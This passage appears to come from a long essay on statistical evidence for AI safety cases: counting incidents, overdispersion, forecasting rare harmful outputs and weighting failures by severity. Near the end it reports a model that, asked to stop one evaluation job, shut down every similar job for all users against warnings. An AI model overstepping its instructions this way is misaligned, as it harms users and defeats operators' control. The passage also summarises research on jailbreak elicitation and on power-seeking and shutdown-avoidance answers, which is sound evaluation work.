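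The counts in Barlow's histograms are still Poisson, because each entry is a whole decay, however many particles it produces. The claim that "everything is a counting experiment" therefore depends on first deciding what to count, which in particle physics is usually obvious from the physical process.

### What counts as one incident

Records of AI failures have no such natural unit. The public AI Incident Database separates incidents from press reports about them. In 2024 it held more than 750 incidents described in over 3,000 reports, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), so counting reports instead of incidents would have given a total about four times as high.

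Separating incidents from one another is harder. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) compares the AI Incident Database with the OECD's incident monitor. The database defines an incident as a harm or near-harm "event", whereas under the OECD's definition a "series of events" can also be one incident. In practice, the OECD monitor tends to include stories that combine several incidents, and the database occasionally gives a group of related events a single title. The paper therefore advises care when using either source for counts.

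*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) combines records from three databases into 9,001 incidents. It counts each harmful event or continuing episode once, together with any later lawsuits or investigations, so that a harm is not counted again when the victim sues. This rule does not settle whether two people harmed on different days by the same flaw are two events or one episode. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) lists this among the field's unsettled questions, along with how to count harm from one model that many organisations have deployed.

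*Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (2022) proposes filing later cases as numbered "variants" under the first incident with similar factors, partly to handle models that produce thousands of incidents that nobody reports separately. This is a sensible way to organise a database, but it could mislead someone estimating a failure rate, because cases with similar factors may still be independent. The count depends on whether the failures share a trigger, which similar faults alone do not establish. If ten users happen to ask about the same unusual date and hit the same bug, those are ten independent failures, but if they all copy the same exploit from a forum, their failures belong to one incident.

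A developer who can group failures after seeing them can pick whichever figure looks better. Reporting three incidents sounds better than reporting 30 failures, but treating the 30 failures as independent gives an upper limit of 43 failures, compared with 88 if they are grouped into three incidents. Testers can prevent this by fixing the grouping rule before the test and publishing both counts with the size of each incident.

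### Varying rates or contagion

Sometimes testers have many failures but no record of what triggered them, and want to infer the cause from the counts alone. Greenwood and Yule had the same problem with accidents among workers. They distinguished two explanations for an excess of repeated accidents: workers might differ in their risk from the start, or one accident might change a worker's risk of having another. One of their tables covers five weeks of accidents among women who made six-inch explosive shells. The heading lists 648 women, but the rows add up to 647.

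| Accidents per worker | Women observed | Poisson | Negative binomial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 447 | 406 | 442 |
| 1 | 132 | 189 | 140 |
| 2 | 42 | 45 | 45 |
| 3 | 21 | 7 | 14 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| 5 or more | 2 | 0.1 | 2 |

The Poisson distribution predicts too few women with no accidents and too few with three or more. The negative binomial fits much better (p = 0.29), and the observed mean and variance correspond to a κ of about 1. This fit could mean that some of the women were more accident-prone, but Greenwood and Yule also got a tolerable fit (p = 0.13) from a formula in which a first accident alters the chance of later ones. The same formula fitted the data from another factory with p = 0.51, and they still refused to treat the fit as support for the theory behind it.

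Contagion and varying rates can produce exactly the same distribution of counts. In 1923 Eggenberger and Pólya derived a distribution from a model of contagion, in which drawing an infected person from an urn makes further infected draws more likely. *Distributions to model overdispersed count data* (Coly, Yao and colleagues, 2016) recounts that Greenwood and Yule had derived the same distribution from varying rates, a fact that William Feller emphasised in 1943. Feller called varying rates "apparent" contagion, to distinguish them from true contagion. If a set of counts follows this distribution, we cannot tell from the counts alone which of the two produced it, however large the set is.

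Clusters of failures can also produce a negative binomial distribution. *Intrinsic Randomness in Epidemic Modelling Beyond Statistical Uncertainty* (2022) derives it from a Poisson number of clusters whose sizes follow a logarithmic distribution, so that most clusters are small and a few are large. Suppose one kind of test has a gamma-distributed failure rate with a κ of 1 and a mean of 2 failures. Another kind has an average of 1.1 clusters, whose logarithmic sizes average 1.8 failures, with 61% of clusters containing only one. Both kinds of test have a one-third chance of no failures and a 22% chance of exactly one, and their probabilities match for every other count too. The limit of 19 in the first table can also be read as 3.0 clusters averaging 6.3 failures each.

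*On the Compound and Generalized Poisson Distributions* (Cansado Maceda, 1948) gives an infinite class of distributions that, like the negative binomial, are both mixed and clustered. The title follows Feller in using "compound" for mixed and "generalized" for clustered, so its "compound" is not the insurers' compound Poisson. Some clustered counts can still be recognized from the data. If every total is a multiple of ten, for example, a varying rate is an implausible explanation.

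The dates of failures are not always enough to tell whether each failure makes another more likely or some systems are more prone to fail than others. In a Pólya process, every failure raises the chance of another and every quiet stretch lowers it. Rockhold and Kilpatrick, who modelled the incidence of illness, note that their methods could not tell this process from a difference in proneness. No analysis of the dates could, because a constant rate drawn from a gamma distribution gives every possible sequence of dates exactly the same probability as the Pólya process does.

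Unlike the factory statisticians, AI testers can restore the agent and its environment to their original state after each failure and run the test again. If the failures then stop clustering, one failure was probably leading to the next, perhaps through a corrupted file or a note in the agent's memory. If some runs remain much worse than others, the conditions differ between runs, and the testers should sample more of those conditions. Differences between prompts can produce a similar pattern, which testers can check for by running the same prompt repeatedly.

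### When a clean test lowers confidence

An assessor who only suspects that trials are correlated can include that suspicion in a conservative Bayesian calculation. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) does this with a simple model whose two unknowns are the probability that a trial fails and the probability that a failure is followed by another failure. The trials are independent if these probabilities are equal, and failures tend to come in runs if the second is larger. The assessor states a prior probability that the correlation is positive, along with a belief about the failure rate.

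The developer in the earlier example is 90% sure that a model's failure rate is at most 1 in a million and wants to claim that it is below 1 in 100,000. For this developer, the table adds a 1% prior probability that the trials are positively correlated, and it uses Salako and Zhao's worst case.

| Clean trials | Confidence if independence is certain | Confidence with a 1% doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% |
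| 100,000 | 95.7% | 95.0% |
| 450,000 | 99.8% | 98.1% |
| 1 million | over 99.9% | 97.1% |
| 5 million | over 99.9% | 38% |
| 10 million | over 99.9% | 0.4% |

The doubt hardly matters at first, but after about 450,000 trials each further success lowers the developer's confidence. This happens because the worst case includes a system with a failure rate of just over 1 in 100,000 whose trials either all succeed or all fail. That system has a 99.999% chance of passing a test of any length. A system that fails independently once in a million trials has less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of passing ten million, so a long enough run of successes is evidence for the system with the higher failure rate.

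Salako and Zhao name some ordinary ways perfect correlation could arise. The test inputs might all be easy, or the procedure that generates them might never produce inputs that cause failure. The procedure for recognising failures might also be broken. For example, an AI grader that never flags anything would record no failures for any model.

Confidence collapses in the last two rows because the worst-case prior sets the good system's failure rate at exactly 1 in a million and allows nothing better. After ten million clean trials, a reasonable assessor might instead conclude that the rate was far lower. Salako and Zhao find that confidence never falls like this if the assessor can justify some probability that the system has no faults. With a 90% probability of no faults and the same 1% doubt, confidence rises and levels off at 98.9%, because clean trials cannot distinguish a perfect system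 from a test that cannot fail.

The effect on a fixed test is perhaps more worrying. In one of Salako and Zhao's examples, a program passes 100,000 tests and the assessor is certain that it has at least one fault. If the assessor is also certain that the test results are independent, the 99% upper limit on the failure probability is 4.7 in 100,000. If the assessor instead gives positive correlation a prior probability of 0.35%, the limit rises to 1 in 10, about 2,000 times higher. Allowing for negative correlation, where a failure makes the next trial less likely to fail, has almost no effect on the limit when every test passes.

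A system with a few failures may have a stronger safety case than one with none, although each failure greatly increases the number of trials required. If a long test contains two or three isolated failures, its trials did not all go the same way, and confidence in the claim can approach certainty as further successes accumulate. Testers can get part of this benefit by planting failures among the transcripts. If the grader catches them, it is not broken, but the real trials might still have been too easy.

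Salako and Zhao's model makes three simplifying assumptions: each trial depends directly only on the one before it, the strength of that dependence never changes, and all failures count equally. The model would be a better description of an agent that corrupts its own workspace than of an exploit that returns after several weeks without failures.

### False detections and dispersion tests

Overdispersed false alarms cause a different problem, because testers can mistake them for real failures. Physicists face the same problem when they compare an "on" region, where a signal might appear, with an "off" region, which serves as a control. In *Bayesian Superiority in On/Off analysis*, Babenov and Satunin (2026) simulated experiments with no signal, an expected background of 10 events and an off region five times as large as the on region. They applied one classical and three Bayesian criteria,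 all of which assume Poisson counts and target a 5% false-detection rate.

They then drew the background from a negative binomial distribution and gradually increased its variance, running 100,000 simulated experiments at each step. False detections began to rise when the variance was about 10% above the mean, and kept rising for all four criteria until the variance was eleven times the mean. Using a Bayesian method instead of a classical one did not prevent this, because all four made the same faulty assumption. Under a rough normal approximation, doubling the variance raises a 5% false-detection rate to about 12%.

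AI testers who use control tasks can avoid part of the problem by mixing them with the test tasks and running both sets at the same time. If the grader flags more outputs than usual that day, false alarms will rise in both sets, and the exact test of Fleysher and colleagues remains valid because it depends only on how the flags divide between the sets. Mixing the tasks does not help with clusters, because a single odd document that sets off eight flags in the test set and none in the control set will still look like sabotage.

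Testers can look for overdispersion by dividing the trials into batches and comparing the variance of the batch counts with their mean. The usual statistic is the sum of the squared deviations from the mean, divided by the mean. For Poisson counts, it should be close to the number of batches minus one. For the women in the shell factory, it is about 960. Poisson counts would give about 646, with a standard deviation of 36, so the women's accidents were clearly overdispersed.

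The test is much weaker when the differences are modest. Four of the 14 Prussian corps in the horse-kick data were more dangerous than the rest, but the statistic for all 14 is 304 against an expected 279, only about one standard deviation too high. Comparing those four directly with the other ten reveals the difference more clearly. They had 74 of the 196 deaths, when an equal share per corps would have been 56, and chance would produce a difference that large less than 1% of the time. Testers who suspect a particular cause, such as one tool or one server, should compare the trials with and without it before running a general test.

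A good fit to a Poisson distribution can also be misleading. Greenwood and Yule warned that estimating the mean from the same counts being tested exaggerates the evidence for randomness. In their example, the p-value was 0.32 when they tested the counts against a mean known in advance, but above 0.9 when they fitted the mean to those counts.

Dispersion tests have very little power when counts are near zero. Suppose testers divide 100,000 trials into 20 batches and see two failures. The strongest possible evidence against a Poisson distribution is that both failures fall in the same batch, but this would happen 5% of the time even if the distribution were Poisson. If the rate varied between batches with a κ of 1, it would happen only 9.5% of the time, so the test would usually miss the variation. With ten batches, the probability under a Poisson distribution rises to 10%. With one failure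 or none, there is no pattern to test. Comparing batches also cannot reveal a condition that affected the whole test equally.

Testers can use more common failures to estimate κ. If the same 20 batches contain 200 minor errors, such as failed tool calls, a κ of 1 would make the variance of the counts per batch about eleven times their mean, which would be easy to detect. Testers could then use the estimated κ to widen the limit on serious failures. But this works only if the conditions that cause failed tool calls also raise the risk of serious failures, and testers would have to argue for that from what they know about the system.

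## Prompts that differ in their chance of causing a failure

Prompts can differ in risk just as servers and tools can, but testers can usually draw new prompts far more easily than they can set up new servers. How much these differences weaken an upper limit depends on how testers divide their runs among the prompts.

A prompt's elicitation probability is its chance of producing the dangerous behaviour in one sample. The failure rate for a collection of prompts is the average of these probabilities, and very different collections can have the same average. If the rate is 1 in 100,000, every prompt might fail about once in 100,000 runs, or one prompt in 100,000 might fail every time and the rest never fail.

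### A thousand prompts with a hundred samples each

Suppose testers draw 1,000 prompts at random from a log of real conversations, run each one 100 times, and see no failures. If all the prompts in the log have the same elicitation probability, the testers have 100,000 independent trials, and the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3 in 100,000 on the failure rate. But if a few prompts always fail and the rest never do, repeating a prompt adds no information, so the testers have only 1,000 independent trials and the limit is 3 in 1,000.

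Between these extremes, suppose that a share f of the prompts in the log have an elicitation probability of p and the others never fail. A dangerous prompt gets through its 100 runs without a failure with probability (1 − p)^100, so the probability of a clean test is

[1 − f · (1 − (1 − p)^100)]^1000

Setting this to 5% gives the largest f that the test does not exclude. Multiplying this f by p gives the upper limit on the average failure rate.

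| Elicitation probability of the dangerous prompts | Largest share of such prompts not excluded | Upper limit on the average rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.003% | 100% | 3.0 in 100,000 |
| 0.1% | 3.1% | 3.1 in 100,000 |
| 1% | 0.47% | 4.7 in 100,000 |
| 10% | 0.30% | 30 in 100,000 |
| 100% | 0.30% | 300 in 100,000 |

If a prompt has a 3% chance of causing a failure on each run, a hundred runs will produce at least one failure about 95% of the time. For prompts with a higher chance, further runs add little, and the limit on what testing can find depends on how many prompts the testers drew.

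The first and last rows are the best and worst cases for any mixture of prompts, including mixtures of more than two kinds, because (1 − p)^100 is a convex function of p (its graph curves upwards). For a given average rate, a clean test is therefore least likely when all prompts are equally risky and most likely when every elicitation probability is either 0 or 1. Testers who know nothing about how the prompts differ can claim only the limit of 3 in 1,000.

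Testers can get the lower limit, 3 in 100,000, by drawing 100,000 prompts at random and running each one once. When every run uses a new random draw, the failure count is binomial however much the prompts differ, so the upper limit on the average failure rate is 3/n for n prompts. The other test also uses 100,000 runs but doesn't guarantee this limit.

Repeating prompts also makes an estimated rate less precise when failures do occur. If the correlation between two runs of the same prompt is 0.5, 100 runs of that prompt give only as much information about the average rate as about two independent runs, since 100 / (1 + 99 × 0.5) ≈ 2. Zhang and Martinez found the same effect when a grader judged one item several times.

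A realistic task for a coding agent might take an engineer a week to build but only a few dollars to run, so it makes sense to run each task more than once. The guaranteed limit still depends on the number of different tasks.

An average failure rate also doesn't show whether particular prompts cause failures often. This matters for security because a user who finds a prompt that causes a failure half the time can reuse and share it, however rare such prompts are in the log. Running each prompt once will seldom identify such a prompt, but repeated runs show which prompts come closest to causing a failure. Some researchers use these near misses to forecast failures that the test was too small to show.

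### Forecasting the worst prompt

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses the elicitation probabilities of a small set of test prompts to forecast the highest probability among the prompts in a much larger deployment.

1. Draw m test prompts and measure the elicitation probability, p, of each.

2. Convert each probability into a score, −log(−log p), using natural logarithms. The score rises with p. It is −2.63 for a probability of 1 in a million, −2.22 for 1 in 10,000 and 0.37 for one half.

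3. Take the ten highest scores. A share 1/m of the test prompts score at least as high as the top one, 2/m at least as high as the next, and so on. Fit a straight line to these ten points by least squares:

log(share) = a · score + b

4. For a deployment of n prompts, set the share to 1/n and solve for the score, which gives −(log n + b)/a. Then convert the score back into a probability.

On this line, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies log p by the same factor. Suppose the line puts the riskiest prompt in 100 at a probability of 10^(−6) and the riskiest in 1,000 at 10^(−4). The exponent then shrinks by a third with each tenfold increase, reaching −2.67 for 10,000 prompts and −1.78 for 100,000. The riskiest of 100,000 prompts would therefore fail about once in 60 runs, compared with once in 10,000 for the riskiest of 1,000.

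The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the study of the largest values in a sample. For many distributions, the largest of a large number of independent draws follows one of three standard forms. Jones and colleagues assume that their scores lead to the Gumbel form, which makes the logarithm of the share fall in a straight line at high scores. They motivate this assumption by analogy to the scaling laws of model training, but the forecasts' performance is better evidence for it.

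The main experiment covered 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological topics. For each one, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 prompts meant to extract harmful information. Each forecast used a sample of 100 to 1,000 of these prompts to predict results for 10,000 to 90,000 others. The models tested were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models, all from 2024. To save computing, the experiment mostly measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, or of a key word in it, which can be calculated directly from the model's token probabilities.

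The table gives the average error, in orders of magnitude, of the method and a log-normal baseline. The baseline fits a normal distribution to all the scores, while the method fits a line to the top ten.

| Quantity forecast | Line through the ten highest scores | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts above a threshold | 0.8 | 3.7 |
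| Probability of at least one failure | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50, but some of the probabilities were tiny, and 72% of the forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten. For safety, the direction of the errors matters more than their size. The line underestimated the highest probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline. The baseline's forecasts of the share of prompts above a threshold got worse with more test prompts, because the extra prompts mainly provided information about typical prompts and not the riskiest ones.

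When the elicitation probabilities are small, the probability in the last row of the table is close to the Poisson value, 1 − e^(−λ), where λ is the sum of the elicitation probabilities. The forecast therefore keeps the Poisson formula but estimates its mean by extrapolation instead of by counting. Jones and colleagues found that the probability in that row can be high even when no single prompt is very risky.

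A smaller experiment came closer to how people use models. Researchers sampled at least 100 replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 prompts and checked whether each reply contained a key word from the harmful instructions. Forecasts of the highest probability of such a reply were off by an average of 0.17 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 1.5. Using the highest probability in the test as the forecast would have given an average error of 0.47 orders of magnitude. These prompts were much riskier than most of those in the main experiment, which probably made them easier to forecast.

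They also tested multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying the model's weights elsewhere, using 100,000 system prompts (the developer's standing instructions to a model). Their forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the baseline. They acknowledge that a model's choice between two written options may be a poor guide to what it would do as an agent.

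The method would not work in the example of 1,000 prompts with 100 samples each. With no failures, every measured elicitation probability is zero and every score is minus infinity, so there is no line to fit. For some substances, fewer than ten prompts produced a failure in 100 samples, so Jones and colleagues had to take 500. Testers who want to forecast from a test with no failures need a better way to measure small probabilities than counting failures.

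The forecasts also assume that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution, an assumption that attackers who adapt to the model would violate. The deployments were at most a thousand times as large as the tests, whereas going from 1,000 test prompts to a billion uses is a millionfold increase. Jones and colleagues expect longer extrapolations to work, but they did not check any, and they leave error margins for the forecasts to future research.

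### Why forecasts err

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, derive where the errors come from. They subtract the highest score that actually occurs in deployment from the forecast and split the difference into parts:

forecast − actual = rank term + curvature term − occupancy term + remainder

The rank term is present even when the true relationship is a straight line. It arises partly because the ten highest scores in a small test scatter around that line, which makes the fitted line too flat. A flatter line reaches a share of 1/n at a higher score, so the forecast is too high on average. For ten scores, the size of this bias depends only on how much larger the deployment is than the test and how quickly the highest score grows with the number of prompts.

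In the example above, the forecast for 100,000 prompts was one failure in 60 runs. That is the rate that one prompt in 100,000 reaches, and about 63% of the time the riskiest of 100,000 prompts exceeds it. Averaged on the score scale, the riskiest prompt's failure rate would be about once in 40 runs. By Schwarzer and Niekum's figures, the average forecast from 1,000 test prompts would be about once in 17 runs. They consider this bias favourable to safety because it exaggerates the risk.

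The curvature term appears when the true relationship is curved. The forecast is too high if the share of prompts falls faster and faster as the score rises, and tends to be too low if the share falls more and more slowly.

The occupancy term is the dangerous one. Suppose one prompt in 20,000 belongs to a type that nearly always causes a failure, such as an attack hidden in an obscure file format. The probability that 1,000 test prompts include none of this type, while 100,000 deployment prompts include at least one, is

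e^(−0.05) · (1 − e^(−5)) = 94%

If the test includes no examples of the attack, the ten highest scores all come from other types of prompt, and the line through them carries no information about the attack. By the rule of three, a type of prompt that never appears among 1,000 test prompts could still make up as many as 3 in 1,000. Extrapolating from the same prompts does not lower that limit, because only types that appear in the test can affect the line.

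In two experiments on this problem, Schwarzer and Niekum tried to train models whose failures are easier to forecast. One was a password game, in which they gave Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, a secret word and told it never to reveal the word. Most of the prompts were hand-designed attempts to extract the word, but about 0.3% contained text that an algorithm had optimised against the model. Each test had 44 prompts and each deployment had 891, so a test usually contained none of the optimised attacks.

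They then trained the model to reduce the forecast error. On passwords not used in training, the squared error in the log-probability of the worst leak fell by a factor of about 60. Training directly against leaks and applying a statistical correction to the forecasts each reduced it by a factor of less than 20. Both kinds of training lowered the worst leak probability by about 40 orders of magnitude, but training for forecastability changed the model's behaviour on ordinary conversations much less than training against leaks did. With a larger model, Qwen3-8B, forecasts improved only about 1.4-fold over three runs, mainly because they were better to begin with.

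In the other experiment, a program had to cross an 8 × 8 grid without stepping on traps. Only about 0.15% of the layouts had traps, so with 96 test layouts and 1,920 in deployment, traps had about an 82% chance of appearing only in deployment. Training for forecastability reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of 14, about the same as ordinary training. After a statistical correction of the forecasts, the error fell by a factor of 52 with forecastability training and 26 with ordinary training. Forecastability training also improved the worst performance on the deployment layouts more than ordinary training did.

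Schwarzer and Niekum found that their training objective often made a model more predictable by making it worse, so they blocked any change that would raise the risk on an individual prompt. A more basic limitation is that the training data contained the same types of rare attack as the final evaluation. The experiments show that training can bring a known type of failure into line with the forecast, but this doesn't help with types that nobody has thought of.

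They also examined real prompts from WildChat, a collection of about a million conversations between users and ChatGPT. They had no catastrophic failures to forecast, so they used stand-ins such as the length of the reply, its toxicity, and the probability that Qwen3-0.6B would begin its answer with an offensive word. Forecasts from 5,000 conversations to 50,000 were too high on average for four of the five measures and too low for the fifth, the total improbability of the reply under the model. One reason for the overestimates seems to be that some scores have a ceiling, which the fitted line can exceed. The shape of the relationship varied so much between measures and test sizes that success with one kind of failure is weak evidence that the method will work for another.

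### Sampling from a less safe model

Forecasts need accurate elicitation probabilities, and some of these are too small to measure by running the prompt repeatedly. Importance sampling can measure them with fewer runs. Testers sample replies from an altered model that fails more often, then weight each failure by how much likelier or less likely it would have been under the original model. For k replies x_i, the estimate is

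(1/k) · Σ [p(x_i) / q(x_i)] · h(x_i)

p(x_i) is the probability of reply x_i under the original model, q(x_i) is its probability under the altered model, and h(x_i) is 1 if the reply is a failure and 0 if not. The estimate is correct on average if the altered model can produce every failure that the original can.

Suppose a model can fail on a certain prompt only by giving one particular harmful reply, which it does with probability 0.0001. An altered version of the model gives that reply with probability 0.5. In 100 samples from the altered version, about 50 are harmful, and each has a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. The estimated failure probability is 50 × 0.0002 / 100 = 0.0001, with a standard deviation of about 10% of that value. Matching that precision with the original model would take about a million samples.

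Suppose the original model also has a second harmful reply, which it gives with probability 0.0009 and the altered version gives with probability 0.0001. The true elicitation probability is then 0.001. In 99% of tests with 100 samples, the second reply never appears, and the estimate is still about 0.0001, ten times too low. In the other 1%, it usually appears once with a weight of 9, and the estimate is about 0.09, 90 times too high. These errors cancel on average, but a tester who runs one test will probably get an estimate that is ten times too low, with a small error bar.

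*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this problem under-coverage. It proposes looking for an altered model that makes every kind of failure more likely by a similar factor. If the altered model made both harmful replies exactly 500 times as likely, every failure would have a weight of 0.002 and the estimate would be stable. But testers can't check that the factors are similar without already knowing something about the failures the original model can produce, which is what they are trying to learn.

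Another safeguard is to take half of the samples from the original model. If the formula treats the two halves as one mixed source, no weight can exceed 2, so a single reply cannot raise the estimate to 90 times its true value. But a failure that the altered model never produces can appear only in the half from the original model, so the limit on such failures comes from applying the ordinary rule of three to k/2 samples.

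Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, did the early work on this problem for language models. They kept the model fixed and changed the distribution of prompts, looking for prompts that would make a small deterministic model produce a particular token. They used 4.3 billion runs to measure the true probabilities, which were between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000, and limited each method they tested to about 65,000 runs. Importance sampling did better than extrapolating from the model's internal activations, and both did better than plain sampling. They warned that importance sampling is likely to fail when prompts that cause the behaviour are hard to find.

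Later research studied complete replies and larger models. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) first showed that a single reply to a request can miss harmful answers that repeated sampling finds. They put 313 undisguised harmful requests to five safety-trained models. The table shows the share of requests that got a harmful answer when the model always chose its most probable token, and the share that got at least one harmful answer in 10,000 random samples.

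| Model | Most probable answer | At least one of 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

They then made an unsafe version of each model by adding a fixed vector to its internal activations, a technique called activation steering. To keep the unsafe version close to the original, they mixed the two models' token probabilities or switched back to the original partway through a reply. The resulting estimates matched those from plain sampling but used 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to measure probabilities of around 1 in 10,000.

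Small changes in wording greatly changed the chance of a harmful reply. Angell and colleagues had Grok-3 write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each request. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful reply was about 1 in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst paraphrase. A tester who measures the risk precisely for one wording can therefore still know little about the risk when users phrase the request differently.

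Estimates from 30% of the paraphrases also gave good predictions of the highest elicitation probability among the other 70%. But the split was random, so paraphrases of nearly every request were in both groups, and the test gives little evidence about new kinds of requests.

The comparison with plain sampling left out prompts that never failed in 10,000 samples, so the evidence for the method's accuracy comes mostly from probabilities large enough to measure by counting failures. Some published estimates are far smaller, including one of 5 in a trillion, and under-coverage could make them much too low. The method also requires access to the model's weights, and Angell and colleagues tested it only on single replies from models that do not reason at length before answering.

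Long agent tasks would be harder, because the weight of a reply is the product of one ratio per token. If the logarithm of each ratio varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.1, the logarithm of the product has a standard deviation of 10 after 10,000 tokens. A difference of one standard deviation then changes the weight by a factor of about 22,000, so a few transcripts could determine the whole estimate.

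The grader's errors also affect importance sampling, which estimates how often the grader would flag the original model's replies, not how often those replies are harmful. If the grader wrongly flags one harmless reply in 1,000, the estimate will settle near 1 in 1,000 even if real failures are a hundred times rarer.

### Reaching a rare failure in stages

Other methods divide a rare event into less rare stages. If a reply must pass through five stages to become a failure, and one in ten of the replies that reach each stage passes it, the overall probability is 0.1^5, or 1 in 100,000. Testers can measure each stage with a moderate number of samples by restarting from the replies that passed the previous one. In *SCARCE*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) estimate that measuring such a probability this way takes around 100,000 samples, compared with 10 million for plain sampling with a 10%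 error.

The stages are hard to define. Wang and colleagues define them with a score for how close a reply is to a failure, calculated from the internal activations of a safety classifier. On jailbreaks of Llama-3.1-8B, their average estimate was within 2.6% of a reference value, although the reference was uncertain by about 28%. The attacks succeeded 5–25% of the time. The low failure probability came only from multiplying this rate by an assumed share of attackers among users, such as 1 in 1,000. When the researchers switched to another style of attack, the error was about 42% until they recalibrated the method with labelled examples of the new style.

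They also prove that, with 95% confidence, the estimate is at most 20 times the true probability. This limits how much the estimate can exaggerate the danger, but a safety case needs a guarantee that the true probability is not far above the estimate.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that samples only from the original model, which avoids building an unsafe one. At intervals, the method moves more of the sampling budget to unfinished replies that seem more likely to end in the rare event. It works best when a reply shows early signs of how it will end, and it would help little with replies that are harmless until the last line.

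The largest reduction in sampling comes from *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, which used 8 million generations to study completions estimated to occur once in a hundred trillion generations. According to Angell and colleagues, those experiments measured the readability of text from a model trained on the TinyStories dataset. Readability changes gradually, so a search can move towards the extreme in small steps. Sabotage may have no intermediate steps, or a model may hide them.

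*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) searches a model's internal activations instead of its text, which is harder to adjust gradually because it changes only in whole tokens. It also warns that finding a failure does not establish its probability. An algorithm may find a prompt that breaks the model but that no user would write. Importance sampling uses weights, and the other methods use stage-by-stage probabilities, to turn a successful search into an estimate of a rate.

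### When an estimate can replace a count

These methods can replace counting when the prompts are fixed and known. Suppose a company's agent receives the same ten instructions every night, and the feared failure is that it deletes a backup. Because those are the only prompts the agent receives, the testers need only their elicitation probabilities under the conditions in which it will run. If the testers can argue that an altered model makes every route to deletion more likely, importance sampling could replace millions of ordinary runs. That argument then becomes part of the safety case and needs its own evidence.

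For a product that accepts any prompt, better estimates of elicitation probabilities only make the count more precise. Suppose testers knew that the elicitation probability of each of the 1,000 prompts in the first example was exactly zero. It would still be possible for 3 in 1,000 of the prompts in the log to fail every time. The guaranteed limit on the average rate would therefore be 3 in 1,000, the same as after one clean run of each prompt. To lower it, testers must either draw more prompts or assume something about those they have not drawn, such as that the riskiest ones follow a straight line.

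Forecasts are more useful as warnings than as reassurance. If a forecast predicts that the riskiest of a million prompts will fail half the time, the developer has a good reason to delay the release and look for that prompt, even though the method tends to overpredict. A forecast of no trouble applies only to the types of prompt tested.

A tester with 100,000 runs can combine the approaches. If the tester runs 90,000 fresh prompts once each and none causes a failure, the upper limit is 3.3 in 100,000, only slightly higher than if all 100,000 runs were used this way. The other 10,000 runs can go to repeated or importance sampling of the prompts that look riskiest. Because those prompts were not drawn at random, the tester should leave any failures from these runs out of the count and report them separately with their estimated elicitation probabilities.

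## Why the number of failures may not measure the danger

Premise 4 is that the number of failures measures the danger. A Poisson count gives every failure the same weight, so a hundred garbled dates count a hundred times as much as the loss of a hospital's records.

### Rate times severity

In the compound Poisson model that Carpenter and colleagues borrow from insurance, the total loss by time t is

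X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + ... + Z_N(t)

The number of events, N(t), has a Poisson distribution. Each event causes a loss, Z, drawn independently from the same severity distribution. The expected total loss is the expected number of events times the mean of Z.

Suppose two coding agents each fail 10 times per million tasks. Every failure of the first agent costs $1,000. For the second agent, 999 in 1,000 failures also cost $1,000, but the remaining one destroys a company's records and costs $100 million. The expected loss per million tasks is $10,000 for the first agent and about $1.01 million for the second.

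A test of a million tasks would rarely reveal the difference, because it has a 1% chance of including a $100 million failure. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 1,000 failures cost that much, testers would have to see 3,000 failures without a costly one, which takes about 300 million tasks. They would need just as many tasks if they ignored the cheap failures and applied the rule of three to the costly ones.

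*Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (2025) proposes a similar mixture for a warehouse where AI robots replace conventional machines. The mixture uses the distribution fitted to the old machines for most cases and adds a small probability of an extreme failure, which analysts can set by expert judgment and revise as data come in. In the coding-agent example, the rare extreme failure accounts for 99% of the second agent's expected loss.

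The failure rate can also fall while severity rises. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) compares an index of incidents involving the most advanced AI systems with an index of their use. From 2023 to 2025, incidents roughly doubled each year while use grew about 4.5-fold, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% over the period. But the largest losses seem to be growing, from an airline chatbot that invented a refund policy in 2022 to lawsuits over deaths in 2025. If the average loss per incident rose fivefold, the average loss per unit of use would be unchanged. Trout and colleagues warn that the data are noisy and that the incident index combines very different kinds of incident.

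Anthropic reported a similar pattern for a single model in its system card (a report on a new model's tests) for Claude Mythos Preview. It described Mythos Preview as its best-aligned model on essentially every measure, but thought the model probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any the company had released. Reckless actions were rarer than with earlier models but tended to have worse consequences. When a researcher asked an early version to stop one evaluation job, it shut down all similar jobs for every user, despite specific warnings to be careful. Anthropic compares the model to an experienced mountain guide, who may put clients in more danger than a careless novice because clients hire the expert for harder climbs.

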